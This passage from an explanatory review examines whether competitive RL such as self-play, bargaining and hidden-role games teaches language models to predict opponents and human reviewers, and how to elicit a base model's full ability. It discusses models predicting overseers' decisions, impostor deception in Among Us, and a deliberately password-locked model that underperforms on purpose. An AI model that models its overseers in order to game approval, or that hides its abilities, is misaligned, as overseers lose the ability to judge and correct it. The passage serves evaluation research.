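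Against the win-stay, lose-shift player, the model ended up winning about 88 per cent of rounds as seeker, while simple alternation would have won nearly all of them. Against the second-order program, it did no better than random play. It lost in both roles to GPT-5.4, a much stronger language model from OpenAI, and its win rate as hider fell steadily to about a third. RL may have given it habits that work on a rigid opponent but that an adaptive opponent can spot. Much of the +38.3 may also come from the earlier fine-tuning, since there are no matching results from before RL to rule this out.

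They also tried a run of 120 updates that rewarded the forecast directly, with more reward the closer the model's stated probability was to the true one. Afterwards the model's forecast, chosen reply and move agreed with each other more than 99 per cent of the time. However, the average squared gap between its forecasts and the true probabilities was 0.117, against 0.078 for a constant guess, and its forecasts tended to go down when the true probability went up. It lost 4.4 points per match. The model had learned to act consistently on wrong forecasts. One possible cause, according to Xie and colleagues, is that all 120 updates reused one batch of recorded games, so the trained model may have met situations that were rare in that batch.

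In a smaller test of another variant, the model's average result as seeker improved from −13.7 to −4.3 points, while the share of opponent moves it predicted correctly fell from 70 to 60 per cent. The test had six matches in each role, so this is only an illustration.

### Using a belief and inferring one

The weak forecasts might come from using a small model, so Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4. They took 54 decisions from six recorded matches, gave GPT-5.4 an estimate of what the opponent expected it to do, and asked it to forecast and choose. With its own estimate, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of the 54 cases (66.7 per cent). With the opponent's actual belief, it chose the best action in 52 cases (96.3 per cent), and its average forecasting error fell from 0.043 to 0.015. Beliefs borrowed from other matches led to much worse choices than the true ones, so the improvement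 came from the content of the belief, not from merely having one in the prompt.

GPT-5.4 could use a correct estimate of its opponent's belief but could not reliably infer one. Using one may not take much reasoning, because the seeker can follow a simple rule, such as searching the attic if the hider expects a search of the shed. In a separate test on 24 matches, GPT-5.4's own estimates of the opponent's belief were worse than a constant guess. The histories contained useful information, because a model trained specifically to forecast from the same kind of history had an average error of 0.019, against 0.059 for GPT-5.4.

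Small models can learn this kind of forecasting if they are trained on the true probabilities. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B this way and told it the opponent's type and settings, its average error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant guess. On new matches, its error was 0.012 with the opponent's description and 0.052 without it. Further training that included examples without the description cut the error on such forecasts by about a third, but forecasts of the most basic belief-tracking program got worse.

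The bargainer's developer has only a reviewer's decision on whether to approve a report, because nobody can supply the true probability of approval the way a simulator can for an opponent's next move. The model would have to work out from a short record what the other party believes, which GPT-5.4 had difficulty doing.

### Playing against a copy

In self-play, the opponent adapts to exploit the model more effectively over the course of training, which none of the programs in the hide-and-seek study does. In 2025 Liu and colleagues argued that self-play produces skills that transfer because the opponent adapts. They compared it with training against three fixed opponents: a player making random moves and two language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against random moves collapsed. Training against Gemini raised the model's win rate over Gemini from 0 to 62.5 per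 cent between updates 16 and 384, but its reasoning scores improved less than they did with self-play. In self-play, the model's win rate against a slightly older version of itself stayed between 51 and 52 per cent.

Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate as a sign that the model was exploiting a static opponent instead of continuing to learn. That is plausible, but finding and exploiting an opponent's habits is a form of opponent modeling, and arguably the form a developer should worry about. A win rate near 50 per cent against a near-copy would be expected whatever the model had learned, and neither win rate measures how well the model predicts its opponent.

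They report transfer to reasoning tests and to other games. Across six games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the self-play model won 59.5 per cent on average, its base model 18.7 per cent, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model 57.6 per cent. On Simple Negotiation, the game most like the invented bargainer's, the instruction-tuned model won 46.2 per cent, the self-play model 33.2 per cent, and a model trained by self-play on negotiation alone 39.1 per cent. The self-play model did better at Truth and Deception, a game it hadn't trained on, where it won 84.0 per cent and the instruction-tuned model won 75.5 per cent. Overall, self-play did little better than ordinary later training, and in negotiation it did worse.

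Some of the reasoning that self-play produced refers to the opponent, but it isn't necessarily good reasoning. Liu and colleagues give an example from Kuhn poker, which uses a jack, a queen and a king, with the highest card winning. The model wrote that its opponent had held the king in both earlier rounds, so the opponent probably had strong cards or bluffed consistently. It then considered betting with a jack to exploit the opponent's habit of calling. But earlier deals don't help predict the next card, and a jack always loses when the opponent calls. The example appears under "pattern recognition", one of the three kinds of reasoning whose frequency they tracked with GPT-4.1. Their count doesn't show whether the patterns the model found were real.

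Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, also found that self-play is a good way to improve at games, but they gave a different reason. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six games against opponents of graded strength, from random moves to a search program of adjustable strength. Before training, the model won 57 per cent of games against random moves and 5 per cent against the strongest search program. Self-play raised its win rate against four test opponents the most. They attribute this to balance. Matches between equals, they argue, are less predictable, so they yield more varied moves and a more even mix of good and bad ones to learn from. If so, any opponent of the same strength might work as well as a copy of the model. Like Liu and colleagues, they measured the result by winning.

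### What a copy can teach

In self-play, the same network plays both sides, so a model can predict its opponent's next move well by working out what it would do in the other seat. If it tends to give way after its third refusal when it plays the buyer, it will learn that buyers give way after their third refusal. It learns to predict itself, and the reward does not train it to learn where people differ.

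This matters less if the copy resembles a person. A base model imitates human writing, so a copy of it may haggle somewhat as people do, at least at first. But anything the bargainer learns about people from its copy must already have been in the copy, which got it from pretraining text. Self-play without people adds the rules of the games and their results, but no new facts about human behavior. If the bargainer's knowledge of people appears to grow after self-play, the most likely explanations are that it now uses its existing model of people better, or that it has learned a general method of inference that it can apply to a reviewer's record. The copy may also behave less like a person as training goes on, since the reward favours moves that beat the copy, whether or not a person would make them.

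Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss also have strategies that protect a player against any opponent. The coin-flipper in hide-and-seek follows one, and doesn't need to know anything about the other player. Self-play doesn't always reach such a strategy, but the closer it gets, the less the model needs to represent its opponent. Mixed games such as bargaining are more likely to teach a model about its opponents, because the best price depends on what the particular buyer will accept.

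### Self-play with an explicit belief

*EpiAgent* (2026) provides the best evidence so far that self-play can improve a model's beliefs about its opponent, which it trains as a separate step. On each turn, a 3-billion-parameter model writes down a belief about what type of opponent it faces, then chooses a move based on that belief. Training alternates between the two steps. The model receives the game's reward for its move, and its reward for the belief is higher when the belief makes the opponent's next message more probable. Nobody tells the model the opponent's true type. For example, if the model writes that a seller is in a hurry and the seller then drops the price sharply, the belief scores well.

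The self-modeling problem is built into this method. To judge how probable a message is, *EpiAgent* has the player's own model predict the opponent's reply, on the grounds that the same model is also playing the opponent. That reasoning would not hold if the opponent were a person. *EpiAgent* also notes that language models tend to converge on similar, average strategies, which would leave little for a player to infer. It therefore creates variety among the opponents by instructing each player to adopt a private persona. A bargainer is patient, balanced or urgent, and a poker player has one of four styles, such as folding too often or calling too often.

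The model named its opponent's persona correctly more often as training went on, in both bargaining and poker. To test whether these beliefs affected play, the researchers replaced them with a random persona or the true one. In bargaining, a reward of 0 means the player got its worst acceptable price, and 1 means it got its target price. In poker, a player gets 1 for winning the match and −1 for losing. All of these matches were against an untrained version of the model that reasons before each move.

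| Game and seat | Random persona | Model's own belief | True persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, buyer | 0.009 | 0.160 | 0.197 |
| Bargaining, seller | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.506 |
| Poker, moving second | 0.049 | 0.181 | 0.232 |
| Poker, moving first | 0.091 | 0.172 | 0.195 |

In three of the four rows, the model's own beliefs closed between 70 and 80 per cent of the gap between a random persona and the true one. For the seller, the invented bargainer's role, they closed less than a quarter of it.

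Training the belief step also raised the average reward. A version of the model that wrote down beliefs but was trained only on its moves averaged 0.204 in bargaining, compared with 0.321 for the full method, and 0.031 in poker, compared with 0.091. So some of the gain depended on the extra reward for prediction, which ordinary self-play lacks.

Much of what RL fixed had nothing to do with beliefs. Before RL, the model made an illegal move in 22.5 per cent of its poker matches, and each one ended the match with a three-point penalty. After RL, it did so in fewer than one in a thousand. *EpiAgent* accounts for this by comparing only matches in which neither side broke a rule. In those matches, its average reward in poker was 0.042, against −0.026 for self-play without a belief step. The advantage is small but in the expected direction.

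The model learned to make only a limited inference. The prompt lists and describes the possible personas, so the model chooses among three or four labels. It had presumably read plenty about impatient sellers and reckless gamblers before its first game. The experiment doesn't show whether self-play taught it to infer a type from behavior or only to apply those descriptions more reliably.

### When wins and beliefs come apart

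In social games with hidden roles, wins can be a misleading measure of what a model believes. In Among Us, a few impostors try to kill the other players, the crewmates, who try to finish their tasks. The players meet and vote to eject a suspect. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this game rather than Mafia because players' claims in Mafia are unfalsifiable, whereas players in Among Us can discuss what they saw.

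*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) presents AmongUs-X, a benchmark based on the game Among Us that asks models for their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting. It covers 21 models and more than 8,700 games, and rates each model by its wins so that its beliefs can be compared with its success. Crewmates' ratings correlated strongly with their skill at detecting the impostor (0.81). Impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with how well they deceived others (0.22). The correlation with survival was higher (0.47), but survival still explains only about a fifth of the variation between models. When models played against copies of themselves, all 21 scored below zero on the measure of deception, so the impostors that won did so by means other than deception.

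From win rates alone, a developer would have judged the crewmates about right but credited the impostors with a skill they lacked. The larger open models were better at detection but no better at deception. Mirakhor also found that the models' stated beliefs were well calibrated, so asking for them is a practical way to measure opponent modeling before and after training. The benchmark involves no training, so its results don't show whether competition improves those beliefs.

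The thesis offers some evidence on self-modeling. Impostors were less effective against a different model than against a copy of themselves, which is consistent with models finding it easier to handle an opponent that thinks as they do. But the different model may have been better at detecting impostors in some of these matches. The other half of the thesis found a similar gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Agents trained on recorded games scored well with themselves and much worse with unfamiliar partners, because they had settled into conventions that only they shared. These agents were not language models, but a model that has only bargained with itself runs the same risk.

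*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition in which 944 agents from 76 teams played four games, including a version of Mafia, and were ranked by match results. The organizers chose games that call on opponent modeling and belief attribution, but match results can't show whether an agent used either. In the Mafia game, a few models made so many illegal moves that an agent could rise in the rankings by outlasting opponents that made errors. The rankings for the simpler games were more trustworthy. *MINDGAMES* published the full record of almost 30,000 games, so other researchers could later ask models to forecast the moves in them.

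### From opponents to overseers

These studies suggest that competitive training teaches models to follow a game's rules and to beat opponents with fixed habits. It can also improve a model's beliefs about its opponent when the model is separately rewarded for prediction, as in *EpiAgent*. Better play alone is poor evidence of better forecasts. In the hide-and-seek experiments, forecasts often remained worse than a constant guess even when training raised the payoff.

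None of the studies shows that competitive training made a model better at modeling overseers, and the most basic reason is that none had a model predict a reviewer's decisions before and after training. The opponents were programs, copies of the model or other language models, and Xie and colleagues say that their programs' beliefs are not validated human mental states.

Even a real gain in modeling opponents might not help a model predict a reviewer's judgment. The players in hide-and-seek have opposite goals, but a reviewer usually wants the report to be good, and so, in most cases, does the developer who trained the model. A model that had learned to expect opposition might predict too many rejections, and its Brier score could get worse even as its bargaining improved. The model also has to predict a judgment about a piece of work rather than a move in reply to its own. That judgment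 depends on what the reviewer notices and cares about, and games with two hiding places or three playing cards offer little practice in predicting it.

The skill most likely to carry over is inferring someone's hidden state from their past actions, since an overseer's approvals and rejections can be used much like a buyer's offers. But RL without an opponent can also make a model better at questions about beliefs, so even a gain that depended on seeing the overseer's record would not show that competition caused it.

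## Comparing the trained model with the most its base model can do

If a model forecasts better after training on bargaining, the reason may only be that nobody had asked the base model in the right way. To rule this out, a developer has to compare the trained model with the best performance that a serious effort can get from its base model. That effort needs a limit, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text and would produce almost any correct answer if given unlimited attempts.

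Li and Liu use the term accessible support for the behaviors a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. They don't claim there is one correct way to measure it. A behavior can be inside a model's accessible support for someone who takes 1,000 samples and outside it for someone who takes 10, so a claim that competition created a skill means little until the developer states how hard they tried to get that skill from the base model.

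### How reward makes a rare strategy common

RL often includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A large β keeps the model close to the base model, and a small β lets it chase reward. If the base model gives response y the probability p₀(y), and that response earns reward R(y), the best distribution under this rule is

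q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A response that starts at exactly zero stays there, however large its reward.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z. Response a becomes more likely than response b when

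(R(a) − R(b)) / β > ln(p₀(b) / p₀(a))

Suppose the base model, playing the seller, cuts its price in small steps in 500 of every 1,000 games and asks about the buyer's deadline in 1. After training, asking about the deadline is the more common tactic if its average reward advantage divided by β exceeds ln 500, about 6.2. If that advantage is 0.5, β = 0.1 gives 5, and the model asks about the deadline only 0.3 times as often as it cuts its price in small steps. Halving β to 0.05 gives 10, and the model asks 44 times as often. Someone who saw only the results would think a new tactic had suddenly appeared, although the base model already used it in 1 of every 1,000 games.

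A tester could easily miss a tactic that the base model uses in one game in a thousand. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.001, pass@64 is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6 per cent. The tester would need 693 games for an even chance of seeing the tactic at least once. In a training run, the tactic would appear about ten times in the first 10,000 games, before reward had changed its frequency much, and that could be enough to start reinforcing it.

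Other tactics are harder to reach because they need several unlikely steps in a row. If a tactic takes six steps and the base model takes each with probability 0.1, the tactic appears about once in a million games. Li and Liu argue that reward alone is seldom enough for a model to learn such tactics. Training also has to change how the model produces its attempts, for example by saving promising partial attempts, rewarding intermediate steps, or bringing in outside information. Playing against an opponent could bring in outside information, though a copy of the model would provide much less than an unfamiliar opponent.

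### Three starting points

Whether RL can improve a skill depends on what the base model can already do, and Qu proposes measuring that before training. The first measurement is whether the model produces complete correct solutions within a feasible number of attempts. The second is whether it can carry out each step when the tester supplies everything else. The second is scored by the model's success rate on its worst step, since one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution. Together, the measurements give three regimes. The reviewer examples in the last column are invented.

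| Regime | Complete solutions | Separate steps | Expected effect of RL | Forecasting a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Reliable | Single attempts improve a lot, and success over many attempts improves little | The model sometimes weighs the reviewer's known concerns, and training makes it do so every time |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Reliable | Both improve if training ever produces a complete solution, and otherwise neither does | The model can name the concerns and can forecast from them, but doesn't do one after the other |
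| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | At least one missing | Little, until other training supplies the missing step | The model can't work out the concerns from past decisions |

A base model might also reach the right answers but fail the tests of the separate steps. Qu treats this as a sign that the tester has made a mistake, since the model may be using a different method, a memorized answer or a shortcut. A model that forecast approval from a report's length would show this pattern.

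Qu suggests testing whether a model has trouble joining steps together by giving it the first part of a verified solution and measuring how often it finishes the rest. A developer could similarly tell the base model what the reviewer cares about and see how much its Brier score improves. A large improvement would mean that the model can use this information but doesn't produce it on its own.

The tester should fix the cut-offs between regimes before training, so that they can't be chosen afterwards to fit the result. It is not yet clear that the second measurement is worth the trouble. In Qu's experiment all three models had mastered the separate steps, but only one improved, the one that had occasionally produced a complete solution in training. Qu acknowledges that the step scores have not been shown to predict anything that complete solutions don't.

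### The dispute over reasoning models

Researchers have mostly argued over what RL adds in the context of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The most influential evidence that it adds little comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. To estimate pass@k, the researchers drew a batch of attempts and calculated the share of all possible groups of k that contained a correct one. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 0.5.

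In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH set. The table gives the percentage of problems solved from a held-out part of Omni-MATH and from MATH500, a set outside the training data.

| Training | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
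| None | 34.5 | 96.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 74.4 | 97.2 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 75.4 | 96.0 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 76.3 | 95.4 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

RL nearly tripled the share of Omni-MATH problems that the model solved on one attempt, but given 256 attempts, the trained model solved fewer problems than its base model. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and an RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

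With that many attempts, the base model could have guessed some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them its reasoning was correct in at least one attempt. Yue and colleagues also left out the worked examples that testers usually include in a base model's prompt, which put the model at a disadvantage and makes its success more convincing.

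Pass@k can also detect when training expands what a model can do. When the researchers tested a model trained on worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, it beat its base model at every number of attempts. So the flat results for RL are probably due to RL itself rather than a limitation of the measure.

The reweighting formula doesn't fully explain why RL added so little. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of most of their own training, and in one test they set β to 0.001. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula would let a correct answer overtake a wrong one that was e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as common, so a penalty that weak can't be what limited the model. RL probably added little because it learns only from responses the model itself produces, so it can't reinforce a correct answer that never comes up.

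Yue and colleagues' models also answered each problem once and received one score. They suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might teach models something new. Bargaining is that kind of interaction, so their results are a reason to suspect that training brought out abilities the invented bargainer already had, but they don't establish it.

### New combinations of old skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that RL does teach new skills. They built a task in which the model predicts what a function does to a string of characters, such as reversing it. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses the task, reports that it has 24 functions, and makes problems harder by chaining more of them together.

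The model learned functions one at a time, and then received RL on problems that combined them. Afterwards it could solve combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions. This ability carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's separate skills. Training the model to predict the next word on the same data produced none of these gains. RL on the separate functions alone didn't teach the model to combine them either.

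Yuan and colleagues also object to the evidence from pass@k. They argue that RL appears merely to rerank a base model's answers when the base model already does well given many attempts. This is a fair objection for MATH500, where the base model reached 96.2 per cent and had almost no room to improve. It is less convincing for Omni-MATH, where nearly a third of the problems remained unsolved after 256 attempts and RL didn't reduce that number.

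Other experiments suggest that RL can teach a model to combine skills only if earlier training included some examples of combining them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of calculations in which each step needs the previous answer. RL improved performance on chains of three to five steps when earlier supervised training had included two-step chains. Without them, RL produced no improvement, even though the model could do the individual steps. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

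*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found something similar with chains of four string functions. With RL alone, accuracy stayed below 3 per cent, even with twice the training budget. Supervised training on combinations raised it to about 40 per cent, and RL then raised it to about 50. In *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning, RL on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69 per cent, but the gains did not reliably extend to problems that needed two skills at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined task.

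Bargaining combines two skills, because the seller has to infer the buyer's limit and then choose a price. If the base model had both skills but seldom used them together, training on bargaining might well teach it to combine them. We would learn little from pass@k alone about how that happened. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, a study of a number game, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) argue that pass@k leaves out what a model learns, in what order, and where its learning stops generalizing.

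### RL on a half-trained model

Most studies apply RL to a finished base model. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints, and applied RL to them. The checkpoint saved after 4 billion tokens solved about 2 per cent of school mathematics problems on one attempt before RL and about 18 per cent after it.

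Applying RL directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, so the model could solve more problems, not just the same ones more reliably. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on worked solutions before RL, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions, so RL did little more than refine them.

That can't be the whole explanation for the earlier results. In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models, with no supervised stage, and found no expansion. The models may also have differed in how much they could already do. A half-trained model has far more to gain than Qwen2.5-7B, which could already solve most of its test problems given enough attempts. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, whereas some base models in the earlier study overtook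 their trained versions only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

The gain at 4 billion tokens is also less certain than it looks. For some checkpoints with 4 to 10 billion tokens, RL failed on some random seeds (random starting conditions for the same training), and Bansal and colleagues reported the runs that worked. They tested only models of 1 and 4 billion parameters. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining increased the gain from RL more than quadrupling the model's size did.

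The tests gave the base model a fair chance. Prompts for the base checkpoints included eight worked examples, the number that had worked best for them. Prompts for the trained models included none, because training had already taught them the format. If the base models had also received no examples, some of the apparent gain would have come from the trained models knowing how to lay out an answer.

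### Why many attempts can't test a forecast

Pass@k works for mathematics because a wrong method rarely gives the right answer. It fails for forecasting whether a reviewer will approve or reject a report, because there are only two possible answers and a model that flips a coin has a pass@64 of almost exactly 1. Every base model would appear to have the skill already, so no training could appear to add it.

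To reduce the effect of guessing, Yue and colleagues had the base model answer their 30 competition problems without any reasoning. They removed the problems it got right only rarely, for example in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, which left 18. They kept the problems it often got right, because those were probably just easy. A model that guesses at random gets an approve-or-reject question right about half the time, so the same filter would keep the question, and the lucky guesses would still count as successes.

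Asking for a probability doesn't help if the tester picks the best of many attempts. Suppose a model has no information about the reviewer and answers 0.1 or 0.9 at random. The tester picks a forecast of 0.9 for an approved report and 0.1 for a rejected one. The Brier score is 0.01 either way, which is nearly perfect, but the tester supplied all the information by looking at the outcome before choosing.

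Averaging the attempts is legitimate because the tester can do it without knowing the outcome. If two attempts at an approved report give 0.5 and 0.9, their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13. The average forecast, 0.7, scores 0.09. An average forecast never scores worse than the attempts do on average, because its squared error equals their average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts, here 0.04. A developer can therefore give a base model many attempts, as long as they produce a single forecast before anyone reveals the decision.

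### An equal effort for both models

To replace pass@k, researchers should put equal effort into getting good forecasts from both models and score those forecasts on decisions neither model has seen. They can adjust the wording of the prompt, provide examples of past decisions, give each model a memory for notes, and do a small amount of fine-tuning.

A base model continues text and may not answer a question, so its prompts need particular care. The developer could show it a log of reports, each followed by the reviewer's decision, ending with a new report and the word "Decision:". The forecast is then the probability of "approved" divided by the combined probability of "approved" and "rejected". The trained model may do better with a direct question, so the developer should try both forms on both models. Trying the same number of prompts on each model is fairer than using identical prompts,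 which would favor whichever model the developer wrote them for.

Examples of past decisions give the model the format and some information about this reviewer. If the record is too long for a prompt, the model can write notes after each decision, such as "sends back anything without a cost estimate", and read them before the next forecast. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it is the strongest of these methods and the hardest to interpret.

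If the developer has 400 graded pieces of work, they could use 200 to choose prompts, supply examples and fine-tune, and keep the other 200 for scoring. The scoring half should come from a later period or from different projects, so that a draft of a report doesn't end up in one half and its final version in the other. Choosing the best of 20 prompts on the cases used for the final score would let luck raise that score. Both models should also average the same number of forecasts, say 16 for each piece of work.

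### Poker players with notebooks

A poker study illustrates how much a memory can change what a model appears able to do. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, play Texas Hold'em against each other without further training, for up to 100 hands a session. In half of the 20 sessions, each player could keep a file of notes between hands. In the other half, the researchers forbade the players to create files. They also varied whether the players received advice on poker strategy.

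The researchers then had a model grade the notes on a scale from 0, for nothing about a specific opponent, to 5, for notes about what an opponent thinks of the player. A note saying that an opponent who bets and then checks is probably weak would get a 3. The maximum scores of players with a notebook averaged 3.0 with strategy advice and 2.8 without it, and individual players often reached 5. Players without a notebook scored 0 in every session.

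The contrast is much less impressive than those numbers make it appear. The grades came from the notes, so players who weren't allowed to write any could hardly have scored above 0, though they may still have formed views of their opponents. Players without strategy advice were also told to "track opponents", which itself prompts opponent modeling.

Their play is better evidence, because the researchers could measure it in both groups. Among players given strategy advice, those with notebooks followed a standard cautious style in 67 per cent of their opening decisions, compared with 79 per cent for those without, so the notes probably affected play. But the notes were not clearly correct. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55.4 per cent pointed in the right direction, which can't be distinguished from chance in a sample of that size. The more emphatic descriptions did tend to be of opponents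 whose play differed more from the rest of the table.

All the players were copies of one model, so there was probably little real difference between opponents for the notes to capture. The results show that a model can start writing down beliefs about its opponents without competitive training, but not what a base model would do with a notebook, because Claude Sonnet 4 had been through a great deal of training after pretraining. If the bargainer kept notes during its games, a developer who tested it with notes and its base model without them could easily mistake an effect of the notebook for an effect of the games.

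### When the gap shrinks

In a new set of invented numbers, the base model's Brier score on the 200 held-out decisions is 0.22 and the bargainer's is 0.15. The developer then applies all four methods to both models with equal effort.

| | Base model | Trained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| After equal elicitation | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Better elicitation closed more than half of the original gap, because it helped the base model much more than it helped the bargainer. If the reviewer approves two pieces of work in three, as before, a model can score 0.22 by knowing little more than that rate. The base model scored 0.17, so it clearly knows something about which work this reviewer likes. If the developer had put all the effort into the base model, the gap would have been 0.02, which would have understated what training added.

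This effort could not get the remaining 0.03 from the base model. Competition may have taught the model about people, but better general reasoning could also account for the 0.03, as could a habit of combining skills the base model had separately. The gains may also have come from an earlier stage of training, so the developer should run the same test on the checkpoint just before the bargaining.

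A gap of 0.03 is also small enough to be partly luck. For each held-out decision, the developer can subtract the trained model's squared error from the base model's. If those differences average 0.03 over 200 decisions, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95 per cent interval for the average runs from about 0.002 to 0.058. With 800 decisions, it would run from about 0.016 to 0.044. Many developers would struggle to collect 800 decisions from one reviewer, which may be the main practical obstacle to the test.

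### Too little effort, or too much

The developer may have stopped too early. The simplest check is to increase the effort, for example by doubling the number of prompts, examples and fine-tuning cases, and see whether the gap keeps shrinking. If the base model stays near 0.17, the gap of 0.03 looks fairly solid, but if it falls to 0.15 while the trained model stays at 0.14, most of the gap came from too little effort. Even if the base model's score stays level, the result isn't conclusive, because a method nobody tried might still lower it.

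Researchers could also test the elicitation method on a model whose ability is known. For example, they could train a model that forecasts reviewers well to give poor forecasts unless the prompt contains a password, and then give it to colleagues who don't know the password. If the colleagues can't recover the good forecasts, their failure to get good forecasts from a base model would be little evidence that it can't make them. If they succeed, that would be weaker evidence that the method works on base models, because knowledge that a developer has deliberately hidden may be easier to recover than knowledge that a base model has never used in this way.

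The opposite mistake is to teach the base model the skill while trying to elicit it. Qu shows that a few hundred examples can be enough to do this. Qwen3-1.7B, which had solved none of the combined string problems, solved 18 per cent of them within 64 attempts after one pass through 100 examples. After one pass through 300 examples, it solved 75 per cent on a single attempt. A developer who treated this light fine-tuning as elicitation would have wrongly concluded that the base model already had the skill.

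In Qu's other experiments, the models had learned only one of the two operations. After fine-tuning on 300 combined examples, they occasionally solved combined problems, but they still almost always failed at the operation they hadn't learned when tested on it alone. Li and Liu argue more generally that supervised training can create abilities when its examples contain something the base model couldn't produce. A reviewer's decisions contain such information, since no pretraining text records this reviewer's opinion of this model's work.

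Fine-tuning a model that has little skill to elicit, such as an early pretraining checkpoint of the same base model, could show how much the decisions themselves teach. If the early checkpoint also reaches 0.17, the 200 decisions probably taught the skill to both models. If it stays at 0.22, the finished base model must have had some advantage before fine-tuning. The comparison is imperfect because an early checkpoint may also be worse at learning from examples.

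Another check is to fine-tune the base model on other reviewers' decisions about unrelated work. Those decisions would teach it the format, and perhaps something about reviewers in general, but nothing about this reviewer's tastes. If its score improves almost as much, the fine-tuning mostly helped the model use what it already knew about reviewers. Few of the models that Oh and Gobet tuned on human choices beat a large untuned one on new experiments, so an improvement that carried over to a different reviewer would be fairly hard to achieve.

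A developer can also report the gap between the two models before and after fine-tuning. Suppose that prompts, examples and notes bring the base model to 0.19 and the trained model to 0.14, and that fine-tuning then brings the base model to 0.17 and leaves the trained model at 0.14. The gap is 0.05 before fine-tuning, when some of the base model's knowledge may still be hidden, and 0.03 afterwards, when the fine-tuning examples may have taught it something new. The amount that competitive training added is probably between 0.03 and 0.05.

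## Removing human material from the pretraining text

Even thorough elicitation can miss something the base model knows. Researchers could avoid that doubt by changing what the base model learns. They would pretrain two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, leaving text that teaches about people out of one model's training data. Both models would then play the same bargaining games, and the researchers would score each model's forecasts of the reviewer before and after the games.

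Elicitation predicts that the filtered model will gain very little from the games, while acquisition predicts that it will gain about as much as the other model. The experiment is less useful for distinguishing elicitation from composition, because composition also depends on knowledge from text.

No study seems to have removed human material from pretraining text to test the effect on a model's forecasts of overseers. But researchers have removed text about other subjects, and one group removed text about AI systems.

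### Taking out "know" and "believe"

The idea of removing particular words comes from research on children. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) names three kinds of language that may help children learn to reason about minds: verbs such as "think", conversation, and certain sentence structures. It suggests comparing models trained on different corpora, such as one consisting mostly of dialogue. In 2023 the psychologist Michael Frank proposed training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", and in 2025 Hu and colleagues discussed his proposal as future work. No one seems to have published the experiment, although a small study could easily be missed.

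Verbs such as "know" and "think" are hard to remove cleanly. Dropping every document that contains "know" would remove a large share of all English writing, and deleting just the word would leave broken sentences. Replacing the verbs with a placeholder would hide the difference between "thinks" and "knows", the cue that models seem to rely on, but a model would soon learn that the placeholder introduces somebody's opinion. Dropping whole sentences that contain these verbs is probably the best compromise.

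Even a clean removal of verbs such as "thinks" would test only one source of knowledge about people. A story like David's can show a false belief through action alone, and a model could learn from many such stories. So if removing the verbs changed nothing, the model could still have learned everything it knows about people from text. The filtered model might even improve on some tests, since Rivière and colleagues found that "thinks" pushes models towards false-belief answers when the belief is true.

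### What filtering did to medical and biological knowledge

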